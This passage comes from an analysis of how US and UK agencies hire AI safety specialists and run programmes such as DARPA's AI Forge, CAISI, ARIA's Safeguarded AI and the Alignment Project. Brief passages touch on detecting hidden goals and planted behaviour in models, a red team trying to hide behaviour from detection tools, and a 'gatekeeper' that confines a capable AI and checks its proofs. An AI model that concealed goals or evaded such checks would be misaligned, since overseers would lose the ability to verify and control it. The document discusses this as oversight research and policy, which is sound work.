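| The $4 million of shares she owns | She sells them or stays out of decisions that affect the company |
| The $2 million she has not yet earned | She normally loses it when she resigns |
| An offer to hand over that $2 million early, as a leaving gift | It could keep her out of the company's matters for two years |
| A guaranteed job when she returns | It counts as a financial interest, so she should decline it |

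It would be nearly unworkable for a programme manager to keep $4 million of shares in the AI company she used to work for. She could leave a bid from that company to a colleague, but so few companies train frontier models that writing the solicitation might affect the value of her shares. An official may be able to get a waiver if the interest is too small to influence her, but that would be hard to argue for $4 million.

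Selling her shares is simpler if she can find a buyer. Staff at unlisted companies can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale, which happens occasionally, and after a listing they often have to wait about six months. Fortune (2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic aimed to list as early as mid-October, while OpenAI's listing had slipped towards 2027. An employee of either company might therefore find it much easier to join DARPA in 2027 or 2028 than in 2026.

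If ethics rules require her to sell, she can ask for a certificate of divestiture, which would let her postpone capital gains tax if she moves the proceeds into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days. She must get the certificate before she sells. If almost the whole $4 million is profit, this could defer about $950,000 of federal tax.

The year-long rule about her former employer would then cause less trouble than it seems. A new manager may spend most of the first year designing a programme and getting it approved, before any company can bid. She could define the problem and write the tests during that time, although she would need permission to deal with her old company if it were a named adviser or supplier.

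The larger cost is the money she gives up. If she earned $1 million a year at the company, she would make $880,000 over four years at DARPA instead of $4 million. Some specialists will accept such a loss. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned over safety concerns two months before any of his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He did not leave for a government post, but an agency needs only one or two people willing to give up money as he did.

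### The managers of the present programmes

The current managers mostly took more conventional routes. Marge worked on conversation between people and robots at the Army's research laboratory. Benjamin Grosof, who designed CLARA, has worked on logic-based AI for much of his career, including at IBM and MIT, which helps to explain why that programme requires automated reasoning. Patrick Shafto, a Rutgers professor of mathematics and computer science, started AIQ. Nathaniel Bastian, an Army officer who had worked at West Point's cyber institute, started SABER.

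Of the five, Susmit Jha, who moved from SRI to DARPA in 2025, is the closest to an alignment specialist because of his work on detecting trojans. None came from a frontier company's safety team or a safety nonprofit. That is unsurprising for the older programmes, but AI Forge covers deceptive agents and goal misgeneralisation, and those two groups have done much of the research on both.

Jason Matheny is an earlier example of an IARPA manager with these concerns. In 2007 he published an article on reducing the risk of human extinction, and two years later he joined IARPA. As a manager he started a forecasting tournament in which teams estimated the probabilities of world events and IARPA scored their accuracy. The winning team, led from the University of Pennsylvania, identified the unusually accurate amateurs now known as superforecasters. Matheny became IARPA's director in 2015. His background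 in existential risk evidently didn't prevent a career there, although he joined before AI safety was politically contentious.

### Paul Christiano at the AI Safety Institute

The best-known appointment from the AI safety field was Paul Christiano's. In April 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, according to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Christiano had led alignment research on language models at OpenAI, where he helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, and then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. His job at the institute was to design and run tests of frontier models, focusing on capabilities that matter for national security, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*.

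The same announcement named Adam Russell, a former manager at DARPA and IARPA, as the institute's chief vision officer. The government can therefore pair a safety researcher with someone who knows how to run a research programme, rather than find one person with both skills.

Some NIST staff reportedly objected to Christiano before he started because of his links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its members' money and careers and has funded much AI safety work. The evidence is thin. TFTC, a cryptocurrency news site, repeated the reports and quoted Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who praised Christiano's qualifications but took the rumoured opposition seriously.

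Christiano kept working for the centre after the dispute, and was still there after the Trump administration dropped "safety" from its name. The OpenAI Foundation has since appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI, and its announcement described his CAISI post as current. Federal employees may not normally handle matters that affect an organisation on whose board they sit, so if he holds both positions, CAISI must do its work on OpenAI's models without one of its best-qualified people.

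### Collin Burns and the centre's changes of leadership

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose another safety researcher, Collin Burns, to direct CAISI. Burns had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and is known for research on finding what a model knows from its internal activity and on supervising models more capable than their supervisors. Within days, while he was still completing the paperwork, the department replaced him with Chris Fall (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). A Commerce official thanked Burns and said the department had chosen another direction.

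An Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes the same events as a director being "hired and then fired within days". His former employer, Anthropic, was suing the government at the time, so having worked there may have counted against him. The department's public explanation does not establish whether it did.

Fall's background was more typical of a science administrator. According to MeriTalk, he had been an Energy Department official in the first Trump administration and then spent nearly four years as a vice president at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs FFRDCs. He resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary and that it expected to name a successor within weeks.

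It had not done so by early November. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has been acting head since Fall left. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) described Fall's departure as leaving federal AI oversight without a permanent leader. Raman is a mechanical engineer who was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University (NIST, 2026), and he also runs NIST, a large standards agency.

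It is now hard to establish who leads CAISI's technical work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would answer to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The report did not name the three, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them directs model testing.

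This turnover gives researchers with secure jobs elsewhere a reason not to join. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its evaluations. If it spent the whole sum on salaries, it could pay only about 50 scientists at the top of the 2025 range, with nothing left for benefits, offices or computing.

### Objections to hiring from AI safety

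Critics of donor influence worry that a few wealthy people could steer policy by paying for the experts who enter government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* makes this complaint about the Biden administration. One of its subjects, Ben Buchanan, who came from Georgetown University and advised the White House on AI, replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to hire AI experts.

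Buchanan's reply addresses legality better than influence. A person can obey every rule and still bring a donor's priorities into government, because the rules mostly cover money and employers rather than beliefs. The funder can remove part of the problem. In 2025 Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation finances much of the field, transferred a stake in Anthropic worth about $500 million to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. An agency's best protection is probably to publish the programme's tests and the reasons for choosing them, so that people who don't share the manager's views can object.

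Other critics fear that AI safety researchers would be preoccupied with catastrophe. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington who criticised Christiano's appointment, has long argued that talk of AI doom distracts people from the harm that existing systems do. This is a serious concern when one person sets priorities for an entire safety institute, but it is weaker for a manager whom DARPA hires to study hidden behaviour in models, because that manager is supposed to concentrate on that subject.

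Former company staff attract suspicion that they will favour their old employer, a risk that the rules on shares and former employers address directly. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic raised another suspicion, that they share a company's wish to limit the military. DARPA answers to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the Pentagon's side of that dispute, so a former Anthropic researcher would probably find it harder to become a manager there than an equally good candidate from Google.

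CAISI's move towards the White House has started a related argument about its independence. Some critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or play down findings to please the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, and a safety researcher considering a job there would want to know who decides what it publishes.

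### Ways in from outside

Prospective programme managers can apply to DARPA directly, by sending a résumé and an unclassified idea for a programme. They must answer a set of questions about the idea called the Heilmeier Catechism, after George Heilmeier, who directed the agency in the 1970s. Applicants explain in plain language what they are trying to do, then describe how people do it today, what is new, who would benefit, what it would cost, and what "midterm and final exams" would show success.

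Alignment researchers may find the exams the hardest part, since nobody knows how to confirm that a model has no hidden goals. A workable answer might be a midterm in which tools must find behaviour that testers have planted in open models, and a final exam in which a rival team that has studied the tools tries to hide new behaviour from them. Planted behaviour would still be a weak substitute for real hidden goals, and an applicant would do well to admit this.

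DARPA's free training service, DARPAConnect, lists lessons on becoming a programme manager and on the DARPA Innovation Fellowship, according to slides DARPA presented in 2024. The fellowship brings early-career scientists to the agency for two years to manage small exploratory projects. It would suit a recent PhD graduate in interpretability better than a senior researcher who wants to run a large programme.

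*NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reported in March that CAISI was recruiting and asking AI experts to register their interest. By September 30, NIST's *Careers at CAISI* page listed all six teams as "not hiring at this time". One remaining route is a research associateship through the National Academies, which takes applications in February and August for the team that studies how people use AI systems in practice.

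Several nonprofits help people enter public service more generally. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with expertise in AI and other technologies in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. It has received money from Open Philanthropy, so the complaint about donors applies to it too. The American Association for the Advancement of Science runs an older fellowship that puts scientists in federal agencies for a year. Both programmes mainly teach people how government works, and neither gives fellows a research budget.

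In 2023 Speculative Technologies, a nonprofit research organisation, offered Brains, a course for researchers who want to design and lead programmes like DARPA's. Brains covers many sciences, and an equivalent for alignment could be cheap. A dozen researchers could spend a few months writing programme proposals, which former DARPA managers would criticise. Even if only one researcher joined an agency, the others would have drafted problems and tests that any manager could use.

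## Britain's programmes led by people from AI safety

Britain has put AI safety specialists in charge of two programmes, whereas DARPA and IARPA have mostly drawn their managers from universities, government laboratories and research contractors. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Parliament created to fund ambitious science, runs Safeguarded AI. The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, runs the Alignment Project. Both bodies come under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so most of the public money is civilian.

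### Safeguarded AI

ARIA works much as DARPA does. A programme director chooses the projects, with advice from expert reviewers, and must justify the choices to colleagues. ARIA is far smaller, with £800 million over five years, according to The Next Web.

David Dalrymple, known as davidad, was the first director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. According to the programme's web page, he is a software engineer who spent five years working out how mathematics could guarantee trustworthy AI. He had earlier co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked at Twitter.

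His plan was to let people use powerful AI without trusting it. Suppose engineers want an AI system to balance an electricity grid. Experts, helped by AI assistants, write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what counts as safe, such as a limit on the probability of a blackout. A more capable AI, confined to a secure environment, then designs a controller and proves that it meets the specification. A small trusted program checks the proof. If the system cannot verify that an action is safe, a simpler backup controller takes over. ARIA called this arrangement a gatekeeper.

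The programme had £59 million and three technical areas: tools for writing the models and checking the proofs, machine learning, and applications. ARIA opened the first funding call, for £3.5 million of work on the tools (ARIA, 2024). It later offered £14.2 million for software and user interfaces and expected to fund three to six teams, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025).

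Universities won most of the theory work. Among 20 of the projects in ARIA's *Funded projects* and its related listings, 12 have leaders at British universities and three at universities in Italy and Estonia. Small research organisations lead three more: Topos Research UK, the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, and ALTER, which received money for Vanessa Kosoy's work on learning theory and AI safety. Independent researchers lead the other two, and no frontier AI company leads any.

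ARIA also funded six teams from fields such as economics, law and philosophy to study who should decide what counts as an acceptable risk. For the applications, it chose nine teams across Britain, two of them led by Oxford researchers, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). Another team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains to find uses for the method.

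### The organisation that ARIA decided not to create

ARIA reserved £18 million, almost a third of the budget, for a single organisation to do the machine learning. The call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ruled out for-profit companies and universities as hosts. ARIA feared that criminals or hostile states could misuse the results, and it didn't expect either to have strong enough governance and security as a host. AI Forge has nearly the opposite rule, since universities are its main project leaders.

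A frontier company could still take part by setting up a British nonprofit with its own board. The two could share a brand, staff and money. Universities could do the same, and foreign founders could apply if they were willing to move to Britain.

ARIA offered up to five teams a share of £1 million to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. They could discuss their ideas with Dalrymple and Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher and the programme's scientific director. Each proposal had to explain how the organisation would stop profit incentives from changing its mission, who would sit on its board, and how it would decide whether to release a model. Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders. They could propose who would own any inventions, but the work would take place in a secure environment to prevent leaks of model weights and algorithms.

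ARIA stopped the competition shortly before final proposals were due on October 1, 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five frontier models had each been more capable than he expected, so he thought companies would soon develop many of the necessary abilities. He told colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. The agency's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed.

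The decision wasted the applicants' time, including that of any teams that had applied without ARIA's money. But ARIA had spent at most £1 million on the proposals, and it avoided committing £18 million to work that its director no longer considered worthwhile. It had warned applicants that it might fund nobody.

### The change to cybersecurity

ARIA then dropped a planned second round on uses such as energy and transport, and moved the focus of the applications to cybersecurity. It had assumed that companies might not make the most dangerous models openly available, in which case a gatekeeper would be a safer way to offer their abilities. But companies released more capable models sooner than ARIA had projected. The existing application teams could finish their projects.

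By May 2026, Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, had replaced Dalrymple as director. He stayed on as technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan for the programme, Ammann moved the £18 million to the software tools. Her second reason for the change was that countries had become less likely to agree in time to require gatekeepers.

ARIA's May 2026 call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), invited teams from universities, companies and nonprofits to build important software and prove that it is secure. Such proofs take a lot of work. Researchers needed about 27 person-years to verify seL4, an operating system core with 9,300 lines of code, and ARIA hopes that AI can do most of that work. It planned to fund three to six teams with £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, but chose eight projects that share £22 million. They include work on containing AI agents and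 on protecting code that runs on Android devices.

Teams keep ownership of their software but must publish the specifications and proofs so that outsiders can check them. If a team has taken no steps to sell or deploy the software within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can give the commercial rights to someone else or require open licensing. At least half the work must take place in Britain, though ARIA allows exceptions for uniquely qualified teams. ARIA does not negotiate its funding terms.

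ARIA also advertised for an independent "red team" to attack each team's software every eight weeks, at a total cost of £2 million to £3 million. The same organisation cannot both build the software and serve as the red team. DARPA also separates builders from testers, but it often chooses a government-linked laboratory as the tester, whereas any suitable organisation could apply to be ARIA's red team.

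Some politicians have questioned ARIA's £800 million budget. The Next Web replied that this is a small fraction of what other British research bodies receive. A technical objection is that a proof covers only what its specification includes, and the specification may leave out a real method of attack. ARIA accepts this and cites it as the reason for hiring the red team.

A safety researcher could also object that the programme has moved away from alignment. Ammann still expects the tools to help people check work done by large numbers of AI agents, and hopes more secure software will protect the public from AI-assisted attacks. Both aims are reasonable, but ARIA no longer plans to train the AI systems at the centre of the gatekeeper, so the programme will test only part of the idea that justified it.

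### The Alignment Project

The UK government launched the Alignment Project on July 30, 2025, a week after the White House called for similar research, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted. Geoffrey Irving, the AI Security Institute's chief scientist, spoke for the project in the government's announcement. He previously worked on alignment at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

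The fund began with about £15 million from a group of governments, companies and philanthropists. By February 2026 it had £27 million, about a fifth of it (£5.6 million) from OpenAI. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and the Australian government. The Canadian institute CIFAR committed $1 million and supports four Canadian projects (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). ARIA is also a backer.

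Researchers of any nationality could apply, from universities, nonprofits and companies anywhere in the world. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says the institute would usually pair independent researchers with an organisation that would hold the grant. Companies could receive venture capital in exchange for shares. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and the institute would consider larger ones.

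The first-stage application allowed at most 500 words on the problem, 500 on the plan and 200 on the budget. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60 projects across eight countries. About one applicant in 13 succeeded, but most of the others never had to write a full proposal.

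The institute's researchers reviewed the first applications, and each shortlisted team then worked with one of them for a few weeks to improve its plan and budget. Outside experts and a moderation board assessed the final proposals, on which those advisers had no vote. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria.

Many of the known winners are academics from outside the usual alignment groups. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable. Stanford University reports two more awards to its researchers, one for a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerous system. Stanford is not among AI Forge's participating institutions,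 so at least some American researchers outside that programme have received British funding for similar work. The nonprofit LawZero won a grant for an AI system meant to judge evidence without pursuing goals of its own.

Recipients own what they invent, but they give the project a permanent, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. Unlike the Pentagon's grant terms, the published terms don't limit this licence to government use. They also don't specify whether backers such as OpenAI may use it. Publication limits depend on the project and the funder. The institute pays monthly in arrears, which could be difficult for a nonprofit without savings.

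### Criticisms of the Alignment Project

The companies' role has attracted the most criticism. Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) reported questions about digital sovereignty, since a British government fund now relies partly on American technology companies. OpenAI replied that its money would pay for more projects without affecting which ones the institute chose, according to Particle's *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. That is reassuring, but the companies could still have influenced the choice because each funder was allowed to use its own criteria. Publishing any scores they gave would show whether they did.

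The advisory board raises a similar question about conflicts of interest. Its members include LawZero founder Bengio, OpenAI board member Zico Kolter, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and a Google DeepMind researcher. They guide the project's research focus, while separate reviewers judge the proposals. The institute said it would take such conflicts into account, but its announcement didn't explain how it had handled LawZero's application. In a field this small, a board without such connections would probably know much less about alignment.

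Quinn's *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI* asked whether safety funding can keep pace with the industry. The institute has no good answer yet. It planned to open a second round in summer 2026, but the fund's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, later said a similar programme was unlikely that year. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants. The uncertainty may matter as much as the size of the first award to a university group that needs several years to train a student.

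### British and American programmes compared

| | US defence programmes | Safeguarded AI | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's background | Mostly universities, government laboratories and contractors | A software engineer with his own safety plan, then his deputy | Alignment researchers, some from frontier companies |
| Who may lead | Usually any capable organisation; only universities and military academies in AI Forge | Universities, companies, nonprofits and individuals; only a nonprofit for the cancelled £18 million award | Universities, nonprofits and companies |
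| Foreign applicants | Often eligible, subject to security and export rules; cannot lead in AI Forge | Eligible, but most work must normally take place in Britain | Eligible from any country, after checks |
| Secrecy | None for fundamental research; official approval needed for other work | Open tools and proofs; strict secrecy planned for the cancelled award | Decided for each project |
| Ownership | Performer owns the results and the government gets a licence | Teams own their software, but ARIA can reassign commercial rights | Recipient owns the results and the project gets a broad licence |
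| Role of companies | Advise and supply models; some win awards | May apply; ARIA hopes they will use the tools | Help to pay for the grants, supply computing and may apply |

The table is weak evidence that safety specialists run programmes differently, because the British programmes also have civilian funders. A civilian agency has less reason to exclude foreign researchers or review their papers. The European Commission, another civilian funder, chose the safety nonprofit FAR.AI to lead a consortium. A safety researcher who moved to DARPA would still have to follow its export controls and clearance rules.

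Budgets explain less than they seem to. Safeguarded AI runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027, so it spends about £17 million a year, more than the cost of ten first-cycle AI Forge awards. ARIA's small size probably helped it cancel an £18 million competition after a few conversations. But DARPA managers can also end work early, so the willingness to stop work isn't unique to safety specialists.

The effect of hiring rules is harder to separate from the effect of the managers. British agencies do not have to follow the American rules on citizenship, pay and shares. The AI Security Institute describes itself as having "a unique structure within the government" that lets it operate like a start-up, and has recruited more than 100 technical staff. If Britain's rules make it easier to hire all sorts of experts, some of the benefit would come from those experts' technical skill rather than their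 concern about AI safety.

The choice of subject is not distinctive either. DARPA's CLARA, which has a more conventional manager, also relies on proof to make AI trustworthy. The Topos Institute had also won DARPA money, so a conventional agency could find and fund the kind of mathematicians ARIA supports. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, DARPA's earlier programme on provably secure software, is now ARIA's chief executive. Attackers in that programme failed to break into verified software on a helicopter, and Ammann cites HACMS as the model for the cybersecurity projects.

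Two British decisions look like the work of safety specialists. Dalrymple's team planned a nonprofit whose board would serve humanity and which would cooperate with other countries to avoid a race. A DARPA manager would be unlikely to propose that, but ARIA cancelled the plan before anyone could see how the organisation would behave. The Alignment Project had its own researchers help economists and mathematicians write alignment proposals, which required staff who knew the field. Sixty of the 101 teams that received this help won grants, but the institute had already selected all 101 as promising, so the figure doesn't show how much the help contributed.
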